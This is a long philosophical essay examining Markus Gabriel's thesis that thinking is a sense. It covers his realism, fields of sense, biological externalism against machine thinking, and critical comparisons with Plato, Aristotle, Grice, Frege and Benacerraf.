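# Markus Gabriel's thesis that thinking is a sense

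## The claim, the book and the realism behind it

The thesis that thinking is a sense is a position in the philosophy of mind that the German philosopher Markus Gabriel put forward in 2018. To the five familiar senses of sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell, physiologists add balance and several others, and Gabriel adds thinking. He argues that human beings have a sense of thought (*Denksinn* in German), which lets them detect things that no other sense can, roughly as only sight detects colour. He means this literally, so a complete list of the human senses would include thinking alongside balance. He also holds that only living beings can think, and concludes that computers do not.

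Gabriel became a professor at 29 and holds the chair for epistemology and for modern and contemporary philosophy at the University of Bonn, where he also directs the International Centre for Philosophy. *Does the world even exist?* (Lüber, 2026), a profile for deutschland.de, presents him as a founder of new realism, the position that we can know things as they are and that what is real is not limited to the physical universe.

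### The book and its title

The thesis comes from *Der Sinn des Denkens* (Gabriel, 2018), the last book of a trilogy for general readers. In *Why the World Does Not Exist* (German 2013), Gabriel argued that there is no single totality containing everything. In *I Am Not a Brain* (German 2015), he argued that the self is not identical with the brain. He turns to thinking in the third book because he sees it as the place where natural and psychological reality meet, and so as a way to join the themes of the first two.

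*Gabriel, Markus, El sentido del pensamiento* (Díaz Rodríguez, 2020), a review of the Spanish edition, describes the trilogy as moving inward from the world to the brain, and then to the thought inside the brain. This fits the order of the titles but is hard to reconcile with Gabriel's denial that thoughts are inside the brain at all.

The German word *Sinn* can mean a sense or a direction (clock hands move *im Uhrzeigersinn*, "clockwise"), and it often means the meaning or point of something. Gabriel writes in his preface that he made the title ambiguous on purpose, with the senses and direction in mind. His main thesis is that thinking is a sense, but he also wants to give thinking a direction at a time when ideologies and propaganda keep it agitated. His example is how much people had recently been thinking about Donald Trump, which he suspects was the aim of Trump's media strategy.

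Neither meaning comes through in the English title, *The Meaning of Thought*. Robert Harrison asked Gabriel about this in *Thought and Perception with Markus Gabriel* (2022), an episode of Entitled Opinions, Harrison's talk programme on Stanford's campus radio station. Gabriel said the title sounds all right "from a PR perspective" but "it does distort the major thesis of the book". A more literal version would be "the sense of thinking". He added that he hardly ever uses the German equivalent of "meaning", since "sense" is a technical term in his philosophy. An English reader who takes the title at face value will expect a book about what thoughts signify, or perhaps about what thinking is good for, whereas Gabriel asks what sort of capacity thinking is.

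### Two theses

In the introduction Gabriel states two main theses, and a reader can accept either one without the other.

One of Gabriel's claims is that human thinking is a sense, just as hearing, taste and balance are. He writes that with our thinking we feel our way over a reality that is in the end open only to thinking, as colours are ordinarily open only to sight and sounds only to hearing. In places he calls thinking a sense *organ*, which is looser, because the thesis likens thinking to a sense such as sight rather than to an organ such as the eye.

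He directs this thesis against the view that thinking is information processing. On that view, thinking means taking in data and transforming them step by step, and the pattern of the steps makes the process thinking, whatever material carries them out. Humans use nerve tissue, but silicon or another lifeless material that carried out the same steps would also be thinking. Philosophers call the general form of this idea functionalism, the view that whatever plays the role of a mental state is that mental state. Gabriel answers that computers think no more than the folders in old paper filing systems did. He sees programs as data management systems that people use to book flights or solve equations faster.

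Gabriel denies that machines think, but he does not predict what they will fail to do. In 2018 he already granted that programs beat people at chess and Go, find patterns in data that no human could spot in the time, and carry out proofs that the best mathematicians can barely follow afterwards. His denial concerns the nature of the activity, however good the results. He writes that a simulation of thinking is no more thinking than a Michelin map of France is France. Better performance would therefore not refute him, but he also cannot argue from poor performance and has to show by other means that something is missing.

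Gabriel also opposes an older idea that underlies the computer model of the mind. Many philosophers and scientists divide the mind into perceptions, which the outside world triggers in us, and cognitions, which arise when we link perceptions internally. If that division is right, thinking has no contact with anything of its own and only sorts and combines what the senses supply. Gabriel rejects the division. He holds that thinking itself makes contact with something, and this claim is the part of his thesis with the most philosophical content.

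The other main thesis is biological externalism, which holds that the expressions we use to describe and grasp our thinking refer essentially to something biological. On its face, this is a claim about what words such as "think" refer to. Gabriel concludes from it that there can be no genuine artificial intelligence in the usual sense of the phrase. He also gives a shorter reason, that data-processing systems have no consciousness.

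Gabriel's thesis that thinking is a sense is independent of his claim that computers do not think, although he presents the two almost together. A sense is not obviously something that only an organism could have, so someone could accept the thesis and still ask why an engineer could not build such a sense. Gabriel's exclusion of machines rests instead on biological externalism. Nor does scepticism about machines require the thesis. John Searle, the American philosopher whom Gabriel cites as a pioneer of the philosophy of artificial intelligence, put the chance that man-made computers will ever become conscious at exactly zero, and he did not need to count thinking among the senses to say so.

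Gabriel's biological thesis is not simply a defence of human privilege. He draws the line between the living and the lifeless, and he complains that many people would sooner credit a smartphone with intelligence than an octopus or a pigeon. He also calls human intelligence artificial, because people have shaped their own ways of thinking over millennia through writing, ritual and social institutions. In his view, then, something artificial can think, but only if it is alive.

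### What counts as real

If thinking is a sense, it must have something to sense. Gabriel holds that it senses thoughts, and that thoughts are not material. He calls the claim that there is more than the physical cosmos "immaterialism". Díaz Rodríguez objects that Gabriel never settles what these immaterial things are. If they are immaterial just because they are not material, the explanation is circular. The objection is fair about the word itself, since "immaterial" only means "not material". Any positive description of these things has to come from Gabriel's general account of reality.

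That account starts from error. Gabriel writes that the real is what we can be wrong about and, for that very reason, can also grasp as it is. If a traveller wrongly believes that the last train has gone, there is a fact about the train that makes her wrong, and she could have held the opposite belief, which matches that fact. So wherever error is possible, truth is possible too. The argument does not show that the traveller can tell which belief is true, and a sceptic could accept every step. Gabriel told Harrison on Entitled Opinions that knowing reality "can be incredibly hard", and that being fallible is central to his realism, since a realist is someone who thinks reality can correct her. He accepts that his own theory of thinking may be mistaken, because thinking is itself something real.

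Many things are real by this test. Gabriel lists stomach aches, Napoleon, toilet bowls, Microsoft, the future, and the unicorns in the film *The Last Unicorn*. He therefore needs an account of existence on which those unicorns can be real without being animals in the physical world, and he supplies one with the notion of a field of sense.

Gabriel (2020), in *The Meaning of Thought*, introduces fields of sense with the example of Cologne Central Station on a Monday morning. A passenger hurrying to platform 9 notices other passengers, a currywurst stand, perhaps a florist and a possible pickpocket. A physicist who wants to know how much energy the station uses notices none of these. The physicist counts the passengers only as part of the energy balance and may not need the concept of a human being at all. Extraterrestrials with other instruments might care only about the number of insects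 per cubic metre. The list of observers could go on without end, and each way of grasping the scene corresponds to a reality with its own laws and sequences of events. Each of these realities is a field of sense, which Gabriel defines as "an arrangement of objects where these objects hang together in a particular manner". The "sense" is the manner in which they hang together. Gabriel had this technical use of the word in mind when he objected to the English title.

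On this view, to exist is to appear in some field of sense. Lüber gives the standard example of a unicorn, which exists in the field of literature and mythology but not in zoology. Fields do not depend on observers, and Gabriel sees no reason to rule out fields that no thinker will ever know about. No field contains all the others, because such a field would itself have to exist, so it would have to appear in a further field and would not contain them all. This is what Gabriel means when he says that the world does not exist.

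The physical universe then becomes one region among many, or, as Gabriel put it to Harrison, an "ontological province". He said there are more real numbers than entities in the universe as we know it. That won't persuade someone who doubts that numbers exist, so his other example is more useful. He said on Entitled Opinions that only part of Stanford University is in the universe. The buildings and the president's body are in it, since physicists can measure them. Physicists can't measure Stanford's legal status or the meaning of what people say in a radio show on its campus. For Gabriel, it is a category mistake to suppose that Stanford as a whole is in the universe.

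A physicalist, who holds that everything real is physical, can reply that Stanford's legal status depends on what certain people have written, signed and agreed to, and that those people and papers are entirely physical. On this view, the legal status is part of the universe even though physicists have no use for the concept. I think the example shows that a complete physical description of the campus would leave out something true about Stanford. The stronger conclusion, that the legal status lies outside the universe, follows only if "the universe" means no more than what physicists can measure, which a physicalist will dispute. The weaker point is still of some use to the thesis about thinking, because lawyers can be right or wrong about a legal status even though nobody can see or smell it.

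On this account, however, even unicorns exist, so it is not very significant that numbers or thoughts exist too. It would be more significant to show that we are in *touch* with them.

### Contact in place of pictures

Gabriel's argument here relies on his attack on what he calls the fundamental error of modern epistemology, the split between subject and object. On the view he attacks, a thinking subject faces a reality it is not part of. The outside world stimulates our nerve endings, and internal processes then produce a picture in the head. We know the picture, but we may never be able to tell whether it resembles anything outside, because we can only check it against more pictures.

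If the senses were a screen between us and things, the claim that thinking is a sense would not help Gabriel, because thinking would be another screen. He therefore has to change the account of sensing before he can extend it to thinking, which is why he writes so much about reality in a book about thought.

His replacement starts from the idea that we are part of reality. The senses, Gabriel writes, are media that connect something real that we are with something real that we are not. They do not look in from outside, "as though through a keyhole", in the English edition's wording. When I hear a knock at the door, my hearing is as much a part of reality as the knocking. In *Markus Gabriel*, an interview in Philosophy Now, he says he does not think anything stands "between us and how things are".

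Gabriel's most detailed example is a Berlusconi voodoo doll that he bought in a Portuguese museum shop. He sees it from a standpoint that he could occupy only while awake and with an intact brain, and the colours he sees depend on receptors that evolved over millions of years. He argues that the real presence of the doll is just as essential to his perceiving as his brain is. A defender of the inner picture would instead conclude from the role of the brain and receptors that the seen doll is a product of the nervous system. Gabriel therefore calls sight an interface, which connects the field in which physicists study radiation with the field of conscious life in which people buy dolls. He insists that the senses do not distort what they connect us with, so this interface differs from the icons on a computer screen, which hide the machinery.

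A man who hallucinates a doll when none is nearby might be in much the same brain state as a man who sees one. Gabriel has to say that their mental states differ, even if neither man could tell the difference from the inside. Philosophers of perception are divided over whether to accept that consequence, and the voodoo doll example illustrates Gabriel's side of the dispute without settling it.

Gabriel's arguments against the opposing view vary in quality. He told Harrison on Entitled Opinions that the brain is at most a receiver, like a television set, which does not produce the game show it receives. Some neuroscientists express the rival idea by calling perception a controlled hallucination. He considers this incoherent, since anyone who opens a skull finds a brain and no people or colours. That objection is too quick, because these neuroscientists mean that the brain builds a model from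 its signals, not that it contains people or colours. A better argument starts from his remark in the same interview that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had to read his instruments. Physical knowledge depends on someone perceiving a dial or a line of writing. Anyone who concludes from brain science that perception never reaches the things themselves must accept that it never reaches the laboratory, the scanner or the brain either, which undermines the evidence for the conclusion.

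Because Gabriel treats sensing as contact, he can describe thinking as a further interface. He says it connects us with physical systems, which is why we can think about them, and also with realities that are at least partly immaterial, such as numbers, justice, love and elections to the Bundestag, the German parliament. A visitor to a polling station could watch people fold paper and drop it into boxes all day without seeing an election, unless she also understood what the paper was for. Gabriel can explain our contact with the doll by pointing to the radiation that travels from it to the eye, but he can point to nothing of that kind for a number.

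## The argument that thinking is a sense

Gabriel traces the belief that thinking is not a sense to a mistake in Greek philosophy. The case he made on Entitled Opinions comes to six steps:

1. Each sense has proper objects, such as colour for sight, which it alone can detect and which mark it off from the other senses.
2. Thinking connects what the other senses deliver. Someone who hears a voice and sees a face understands that the voice comes from that person.
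3. Plato and Aristotle concluded that thinking is not itself a sense, because it combines the others.
4. That does not follow, because a sense could have other senses among its objects.
5. What thinking seemed to lack was a proper object of its own, and thoughts supply it.
6. A sense is a fallible way of being in touch with a reality. Thinking is a fallible way of being in touch with thoughts, so it is a sense.

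Gabriel calls it a "non sequitur" to conclude that thinking is not a sense because it combines what the senses provide, and he is right about the logic. Something that combines information from the senses could also be a sense itself. But combining does not show that it is one, so Gabriel's point only removes an objection. His positive case rests on the proper object of thinking and on the definition of a sense.

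### What Plato and Aristotle argued

The passage in Plato closest to the reasoning Gabriel describes is *Theaetetus* 184–186. Socrates argues that we see and hear *through* our eyes and ears but *with* the soul. Otherwise the senses would sit in us like the warriors in the wooden horse, each with its own perceptions and nobody to have them all. He then points out that we can think of a sound and a colour that both exist, that they differ and that together they are two. We can't learn this through hearing or sight, because we can't hear the colour or see the sound. If we wanted to know whether both were salty, we could use the tongue. But Theaetetus can't name an organ for existence, difference or number, and he concludes that the soul examines these by itself.

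Plato separates thinking from the senses because it works without an organ, not because it combines them. In the *Theaetetus* he also lists objects of thinking, including existence, sameness, number, beauty and goodness. Gabriel, however, told Harrison that Plato and Aristotle both considered the idea of thinking as a sense but couldn't say what its proper objects would be. Gabriel also credits Plato with a doctrine of five senses. Earlier in the dialogue (156b), Socrates counts pleasure, pain, desire and fear as perceptions along with sight and hearing, and adds that countless others have no name. Plato may not have shared this theory, which Socrates associates with Protagoras, but it does not set the number of senses at five.

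Another of Plato's reasons is more awkward for Gabriel. Socrates says that people and animals perceive from birth, whereas reasoning about what they perceive comes late and with much schooling, if at all. Gabriel can answer that the senses need schooling too. According to Díaz Rodríguez's *Gabriel, Markus, El sentido del pensamiento*, Gabriel holds that what we know affects what we sense, so a coffee expert and a casual drinker taste different things in the same cup. This makes perceiving more like reasoning, but hardly anyone does trigonometry without lessons, and the casual drinker needs none to taste coffee.

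Gabriel's history is less reliable on Aristotle. He told Harrison that Aristotle argued from five elements to five senses. Aristotle does argue from the elements in *De anima* (III.1), but not by matching their number to the number of senses. He says animals sense some things by direct contact, through touch, and the rest through a medium, with organs that consist of air or water. Animals already have organs of both kinds, so he concludes that no sense is missing unless there is a kind of body that nobody on earth has encountered. In *On Sense and Sensible Objects*, he remarks that people who try to pair senses with elements have trouble because there are five senses and only four elements. (His own fifth element makes up the heavens and has no role in the argument.) Gabriel's low opinion of the reasoning is still justified, since sharks detect electric fields with a sense Aristotle didn't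 know about.

A more serious mismatch concerns what Aristotle called the common sense (*koinē aisthēsis*), the perceptual capacity that spans the separate senses. Gabriel identifies it with thinking in a passage of *Der Sinn des Denkens*, which his translator Laura Carugati quotes in her introduction to *En torno a la inteligencia artificial*, a volume of lectures he gave in Argentina in 2019. He writes that all the sense modalities share objectivity, meaning that they are prone to error but not always wrong. He says that this shared feature is Aristotle's common sense, and that the common sense is nothing other than human thinking. This step is hard to follow, because a feature that all the senses share is not a further sense.

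Aristotle's common sense is not a kind of thinking either. In *De anima* III.2 he asks how we tell white from sweet, since we can't see sweetness or taste white. He answers that a single thing must grasp both, or it would be as if one person perceived the white and another the sweet. It must grasp them by perceiving, because both are things we perceive. García (2023), in *Discernimiento, unidad y reflexividad del sentir en Aristóteles y Merleau-Ponty*, also finds in Aristotle a perception that discriminates and unifies without help from the intellect. A reviewer in Times Higher Education describes the common sense as a faculty that enables animals to sense that they are sensing. On this account, a dog that connects its owner's voice with its owner's face does what Gabriel's argument assigns to thinking. Aristotle does describe thinking as synthesis in III.6, but there he means combining thoughts,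 such as "diagonal" and "incommensurable", into something true or false.

The inference Gabriel attacks is therefore not Aristotle's, and Aristotle's own reasons for separating thinking from perceiving are harder to dismiss. In III.3 he reports that earlier thinkers, including Empedocles, equated the two, and he complains that they failed to explain error. He holds that perception of proper objects is true, or hardly ever false, while thinking often goes wrong. Someone who sees something white is not wrong about the white, but may be wrong about what the white thing is. Aristotle thus uses liability to error to distinguish thinking from the most basic work of the senses, whereas Gabriel treats it as part of what a sense is.

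The evidence on this point favours Gabriel, because sight can mislead us about its own proper object. In the vision scientist Edward Adelson's checkerboard illusion, two squares of exactly the same grey look like different shades, even to someone who has measured them and knows they match. A defender of Aristotle cannot attribute this error to judgement, since the squares still look different when the judgement is correct.

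In III.4 Aristotle writes that the intellect is related to what we can think as the senses are to what we can perceive, so, like Gabriel, he gives thinking its own objects. But he denies that the intellect has a bodily organ. He also notes that we can't hear a quiet noise after a deafening one, whereas thinking about something difficult makes simpler things easier to think about. This difference is real, but Gabriel's definition of a sense doesn't exclude it. Early Buddhist texts do list the mind as a sixth sense, alongside the eye, ear, nose, tongue and body.

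### Fallible contact

Gabriel's definition of a sense has two parts, contact and fallibility. He takes the contact almost literally. He reminded Harrison that Aristotle calls thinking a kind of touching in the *Metaphysics*, and that "concept" comes from a Latin word for grasping. But in Aristotle's fullest remark on the subject (IX.10), the touching can't go wrong. Aristotle writes that with simple, uncompounded things, truth is touching them and ignorance is not touching them. Gabriel also treats thinking as contact, but he holds that it can be mistaken.

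A sense can be fallible even though someone who is really in touch with something has not missed it. Gabriel (2026), in *Sinn und Unsinn*, the German edition of a book published in English in 2024, distinguishes claims to know, which can fail, from knowledge, which can't, because we use "knowledge" only for the cases that succeed. Someone who knows may still be unable to tell that she does. We can treat the senses the same way. Sight as a capacity is fallible, but when it works, it puts us in touch with the thing itself.

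Gabriel borrows another image from the *Theaetetus* to explain how thinking can fail. Socrates compares a person's knowledge to birds in an aviary, and a mistake to catching the wrong bird. A man who takes eleven for twelve has reached for one number and caught the other. Gabriel concludes that error is partly correct, since the man did catch a bird. The model suits a theory of thinking as contact, but Socrates soon abandons it because he finds it absurd that grasping a piece of knowledge should make someone ignorant. Plato's birds are also inside the soul, whereas Gabriel needs thinking to make contact with things outside it.

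Schaub (2015) observes in *Krux des Sinnlichen* that philosophers have often criticized the senses for their errors. Gabriel instead treats the capacity for error as part of what makes something a sense. He titles a part of the first chapter of *The Meaning of Thought* "The meaning of 'sense', or: the many ways of being wrong". Even pain fits the definition, if we treat it as he does, as the sense by which we detect that something is wrong with the body. Pain can be wrong too, as when an amputee feels pain in a missing foot.

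Mathematics is the hard case for the claim that thinking is fallible, because calculating with pure numbers looks like the one activity in which a careful thinker cannot go wrong. Gabriel replied on Entitled Opinions that nobody knows everything about the trigonometric functions and that mathematics is nowhere near its end. This shows that mathematicians are ignorant of some things, not that they make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's failed proof of the four colour theorem is better evidence. He published it in 1879 to show that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the gap. The theorem was true but the proof was invalid, which shows that even pure thinking is fallible.

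However, fallibility alone does not show that we are in contact with something. Someone who guesses the number of sweets in a jar may be right or wrong, but she is not in touch with the number either way. The definition also covers more than Gabriel wants. Memory would count as a sense, because it connects us with the past and is sometimes wrong. So would testimony, because a friend who tells us that the last train has gone can put us in touch with that fact, and friends sometimes make mistakes.

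The obvious fix is to require a proper object as well. This excludes testimony, because there was usually another way for somebody to find out what a friend tells us. Memory is harder to exclude, because one could say that only memory gives access to the past. Aristotle assigned memory to the perceptual part of the soul, so Gabriel might accept it as a sense. But the revised definition can no longer support the thesis by itself, because whether thinking is a sense now depends on whether thoughts are there for it to detect.

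### Receiving and doing

Gabriel's model of contact is the interface. In his example of the Berlusconi doll, he writes that he could not occupy his standpoint if he no longer remembered the doll, and that his ability to recognise it is part of that standpoint. Recognition seems to belong to thinking, but he counts it as part of seeing, as he should if he wants to reject the division between perceptions and cognitions.

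His comparison of the brain to a television set, as a mere receiver, fits less well. A television produces a picture on its screen, and the viewer watches that picture, not the studio, so anyone who believes in pictures in the head could adopt the comparison too. It does support the narrower point that an injury that ends someone's ability to see or do arithmetic doesn't prove that the brain was making the colours or the numbers, just as breaking the set ends the viewing without cancelling the show.

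If the brain is a receiver, thinking should largely happen to us. Immanuel Kant held instead that thinking is something we do. He divided knowledge between sensibility, which takes in what affects us, and the understanding, which forms judgements by its own activity. On this division, the idea that thinking is a sense is close to a contradiction. Gabriel replied on Entitled Opinions that thinking is "much more of a passive organ than we sometimes believe", and that we produce nothing relevant when we think.

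This argument has some merit. A child who adds seven and five doesn't choose the answer twelve, and people often have good ideas when they aren't looking for them. Sensing is also partly active. People sniff, turn their heads and run their fingers along an edge, and Gabriel stresses that we perceive some things only at the expense of others. But choosing what to perceive doesn't produce it, so the effort that goes into thinking doesn't by itself disqualify it as a sense.

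The reply leaves out that we are held responsible for our thoughts. We ask people why they believe that the last train has gone, and we blame them if they believe it for a bad reason, whereas nobody needs a reason for seeing red. Díaz Rodríguez writes that anyone who has read the *Theaetetus* will raise an eyebrow at Gabriel's definition of thinking as grasping thoughts. He doesn't explain why, but one passage (189e) would justify that reaction. Socrates describes thinking there as a conversation in which the soul asks itself questions and answers them, which sounds much more like doing something than receiving something.

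Gabriel's own books also fit badly with what he told Harrison. In the preface to *Der Sinn des Denkens*, he calls philosophical thinking a creative process and says that we produce new realities by connecting distant ones in thought. In *Sinn und Unsinn*, he argues that if getting things right simply happened to us, it would be a mental event beyond our control and not an achievement, a claim Kant could have agreed with. Hernán Borisonik, in his preface to Gabriel's Argentine lectures, suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. On his reading, thinking picks up what is already there and creates only the forms in which we express it. This is probably the most consistent version of the view, although a mathematician who spends years on a proof seems to be doing more than looking for the right words.

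### Grice's four criteria

The British philosopher H. P. Grice offered a stricter test in "Some Remarks about the Senses" (1962). He asked how we tell one sense from another and considered four criteria: what the sense detects, what its experiences are like, which physical conditions it responds to, and which organ it works through. Grice wanted to distinguish the senses we have, not to define what a sense is, but any proposed new sense should meet his criteria reasonably well.

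Thinking fits poorly with the idea that each sense has its own organ. Gabriel told Harrison that the candidate organ for thinking is the brain, or part of the nervous system, and called the matter complicated. But the brain is also involved in seeing and hearing. Sight also depends on the eye, and balance on the inner ear, whereas thinking has no such additional organ.

Thinking also lacks a physical stimulus, since nothing travels from a number to a mathematician as light travels to the eye. Gabriel sees this as a strength, because the other senses keep to our surroundings while thinking can concern other universes and the infinite. For this reason he calls the sense of thought a nooscope (*Nooskop*), an instrument for scouting out what lies beyond. His best defence is that other senses on his list have similar trouble. According to Díaz Rodríguez, Gabriel recognises a sense of time, and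 nobody has found a sense organ for time or a kind of energy that carries duration. But a sceptic may conclude that the "sense" of time is only a manner of speaking.

Grice thought that a difference in how experiences feel is a good reason to distinguish two senses. He imagined Martians with two pairs of eyes, both of which detect colours and shapes, who insist that seeing with one pair feels nothing like seeing with the other. Philosophers disagree about whether thinking has a feel of its own. A Finn and a visitor who knows no Finnish can hear the same sentence on the radio and have very different experiences of it. Some philosophers take the difference to be what understanding a thought is like. Others attribute it to the images, feelings and inner speech that the words set off in the Finn.

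Gabriel's case is strongest on the last criterion, that a sense has objects of its own. He takes the proper object of thinking to be the thought, not the thing the thought is about, so it doesn't matter that we can also think about things we see, hear or smell. A traveller on an empty platform can see the rails and the clock. She can't see *that the last train has gone* in the way she sees the colour of the clock, and she can't hear or smell it either. By this criterion thinking has as good a claim to be a sense as sight does, provided that she detected the thought rather than creating it by thinking it.

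## Thoughts as the objects of this sense

The German logician Gottlob Frege wrote in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918) that when we think, we grasp thoughts and do not produce them. On this view, the traveller detected the thought rather than creating it. Gabriel adopts Frege's formula that thinking is the grasping of thoughts.

### What Frege meant by a thought

Frege uses "thought" for anything that can be true or false. Commands and wishes do not express thoughts in this sense, but some questions do. "Has the last train gone?" and "The last train has gone" express the same thought, but the second also adds the claim that it is true. Frege therefore separates three acts. Thinking is grasping a thought, judging is recognising that it is true, and asserting is making the judgement known. A scientist often grasps a thought as a question long before she can judge it.

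Frege also makes the point about the last train, that no ordinary sense detects a thought, using the example of a sunrise. He writes that the sun sends rays into our eyes, but *that the sun has risen* is not something that emits rays. We recognise that it is true with the help of what we see. Sometimes we can recognise that a thought is true without such help. For example, someone who notices that she smells nothing at the moment has no smell to go by.

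Thoughts are also not private, unlike what Frege calls "ideas" (*Vorstellungen*), which are whatever belongs to one person's inner life, such as impressions, moods and wishes. An idea needs someone who has it, and no two people can have the same one. Frege imagines picking a strawberry on a walk with a colour-blind companion. Both see the same strawberry, but each has his own impression of it, and nobody could compare the two impressions side by side.

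If one pupil works out the Pythagorean theorem on Monday and another on Friday, there are two acts of thinking but only one theorem. If the theorem were an idea, Frege argues, each person would have their own, and no two people could contradict each other about it. Two mathematicians who disagreed would be like two men arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket. Frege concludes that thoughts belong to a "third realm", distinct from outer things and ideas. The theorem was true before anyone discovered it, just as a planet was there before anyone saw it.

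This argument works well against the view that thoughts are private, but thoughts might be shared in the way that dances are. Two couples can dance the same waltz, although no waltz existed before there were dancers. Some philosophers, including Scott Soames and Peter Hanks, similarly see what we think as a type of act that many people can perform. If they are right, thinkers perform thoughts rather than detect them. Frege could reply that astronomers apply mathematical truths to events that happened before anyone on earth knew those truths. His opponents could answer that we also date those events with a calendar that nobody had at the time.

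### From grasping to sensing

Frege used the word "grasp" (*fassen*) for our relation to thoughts. He wanted a separate word because he held that we don't have a thought as we have a sense impression, which is part of our inner life, or see it as we see a star. He added that a special mental capacity, the power of thinking (*Denkkraft*), must correspond to this grasping. Gabriel's new step is to count this capacity, whose objects no ordinary sense can reach, among the senses.

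Frege warns in a footnote that "grasp" is a figure of speech. Gabriel said on Entitled Opinions that it is "probably not even a metaphor", but in *Sinn und Unsinn* he calls it a largely dead metaphor. He also describes Frege there as the last great figure in the history of logic to pay attention to how knowledge resembles touch.

Frege keeps thinking apart from the senses because perceiving something requires sense impressions and grasping a thought does not. But he plays down this contrast himself. Two people who look at a tree have different images on their retinas, yet both see the tree in the same place. If they had only their impressions, each would remain shut up in an inner world, so seeing the tree also requires something non-sensible. Frege suggests that something non-sensible could also lead us to thoughts, without any impressions. On this account, seeing a tree and grasping a thought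 share the decisive part, and whether thinking is a sense depends on whether a sense needs impressions. Gabriel defines a sense as fallible contact and doesn't mention impressions, so to this extent he and Frege disagree only about how to use the word "sense".

Frege did not specify what the non-sensible addition is. *Demythologizing the Third Realm* (2015) proposes that language enables us to grasp thoughts. That would make thinking less like hearing, since children have to learn a language from other people. Gabriel writes only that reflection and language have developed the sense of thought especially far in humans, which is compatible with some animals thinking without words.

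Gabriel and Frege differ more seriously over the thinker. Gabriel complains that Frege never explained how thinking could be something a thinker does, because Frege feared that bringing in the thinker would make thoughts less objective. Gabriel considers this fear mistaken. He argues that we can understand falsehood only if we understand what it is for *someone* to get something wrong.

### Immaterialism and the nooscope

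Gabriel's immaterialism, the claim that there is more than the physical cosmos, covers thoughts as well as numbers. Gabriel writes that thoughts are neither brain states nor any kind of physically measurable information processing. He adds that people must be alive and in some bodily state to have thoughts. A person therefore needs a living body to think of the Pythagorean theorem, which does not itself depend on a body.

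Frege argued against identifying thoughts with brain processes, because processes simply happen and cannot sensibly be called true. In a fragment on logic from 1897, which appears in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he says that calling the dance of atoms in a brain true would be as absurd as calling an eddy in a river true, even if the atoms danced a thousand times more lively than gnats on a summer evening.

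A physicalist can reply that a printed timetable is only ink on paper and can still be wrong about the last train. Frege's remarks on pictures suggest an answer. A picture of Cologne Cathedral can be called true only if someone intends it to show the cathedral, and what is then true or false is the thought that the picture matches the building. The physicalist therefore still has to explain how ink or a brain state can be about anything. Some philosophers have tried to explain this by what normally causes the state, and the comparison with an eddy doesn't rule this out.

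The nooscope thesis adds to immaterialism a claim about how far thinking reaches. Gabriel's examples are mathematics, which represents the infinite, and quantum mechanics, which he takes to refer to other universes. He contrasts thinking with senses confined to our "nearer surroundings." The contrast is loose, since people can see the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, without a telescope. It fits other universes better, because we receive nothing from them, whereas Andromeda's light does reach us.

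Other universes are a weak example for a different reason, since some physicists infer them from quantum mechanics and others deny that they exist. If there are none, people who think about them are in touch only with thoughts, such as the false thought that there are many universes. This is consistent with the claim that thoughts are the proper objects of thinking, but it shows that being in touch with a thought about something is different from being in touch with the thing.

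Mathematics provides a better case, and Gabriel's own example was the trigonometric functions. Suppose a student thinks that doubling an angle always doubles its sine:

sin 2*x* = 2 sin *x*

She tries 0° and 180° and gets 0 on both sides each time. At 90°, however, the left side is the sine of 180°, which is 0, while the right side is 2. She then finds the correct formula, sin 2*x* = 2 sin *x* cos *x*. It follows from the rule for the sine of a sum, sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*, when *y* = *x*.

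The correct formula holds for infinitely many angles. Nobody could check them all, but the student can prove it in one line from the rule for sums. This is the most persuasive part of the nooscope thesis, because sight could show her only one drawn triangle after another. She also isn't free to decide the answer, the way a reader of fiction sometimes is. Gabriel said on Entitled Opinions that novels always leave out some facts about their characters, such as Anna Karenina's favourite song, and that readers may fill these gaps when they interpret the novel.

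It is less clear how her sense of thought failed her. On Frege's account, she grasped the false thought, or she could not have tested it. Her mistake was *judging* it true. In Gabriel's version of Plato's aviary, the right bird is a true thought and the wrong bird is a false one. But a mathematician who sets out to refute a conjecture catches a false thought on purpose and makes no mistake. Gabriel could count judging as part of thinking, contrary to Frege's usage. He could also adopt Frege's remark that a fact is a true thought and say that the sense of thought aims at facts. On that view, the student was looking for a fact but caught a false thought.

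### Causal contact

Frege and Gabriel both hold that thoughts are real, but they differ on how thoughts affect us. Frege draws on the link between the German words *wirklich* ("real") and *wirken* ("to have an effect"). Things that are real in the usual sense act on each other and change. Thoughts are timeless and do not change in themselves, but he concedes that something with no effects at all would be nothing to us. He answers that a thought has effects when someone grasps it and takes it to be true. For example, a builder who accepts the Pythagorean theorem may lay out a wall accordingly, so the theorem indirectly affects where the bricks are placed.

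Frege contrasts communicating a thought with handing someone a hammer. The hammer leaves the giver's control, and the pressure of the receiver's hand slightly changes it. When someone communicates a thought, nothing leaves his control, and the thought stays as it was. Frege concludes that thoughts are not wholly unreal, but are real in quite a different way from things.

In this account the thinker has to act first. Sight works the other way round, since light from Gabriel's Berlusconi doll has to reach his eye before he can see it. Gabriel seems to want thinking to work more like sight. He said on Entitled Opinions that thoughts are real "in the fullest possible sense" and that thinking "has to stand in a causal relation with thoughts". He admitted that this sounds odd, but blamed metaphysical assumptions inherited from Plato and Aristotle.

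There is a more recent reason to find it odd. In "Mathematical Truth" (1973), the American philosopher Paul Benacerraf compared two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

(A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 is 1 + 2 + 3.) The sentences look alike, so we would expect them to be true in the same way. If the first is true because there are three such cities, the second is true because there are three such numbers, and numbers are objects. Benacerraf also assumed that knowing about an object requires some causal connection with it. We may know about a city because we have been there, or because someone who has been there told us. But numbers are not in space or time and cause nothing, so the most natural account of what makes mathematics true leaves unexplained how anyone could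 know it.

The logician Kurt Gödel held a view much like Gabriel's. He wrote that we have something like a perception of the objects of set theory, since its axioms force themselves on us as true. Benacerraf objected that nobody had explained how this perception connects us with those objects. Calling thinking a sense doesn't explain the connection either.

Few philosophers now accept the causal theory of knowledge that Benacerraf relied on, but the problem doesn't depend on it. Hartry Field argued in 1989 that mathematicians' beliefs are mostly right and that this would be an astonishing coincidence if nothing explained it. In any case, Gabriel can't avoid the problem by rejecting the causal theory, because he says the relation is causal.

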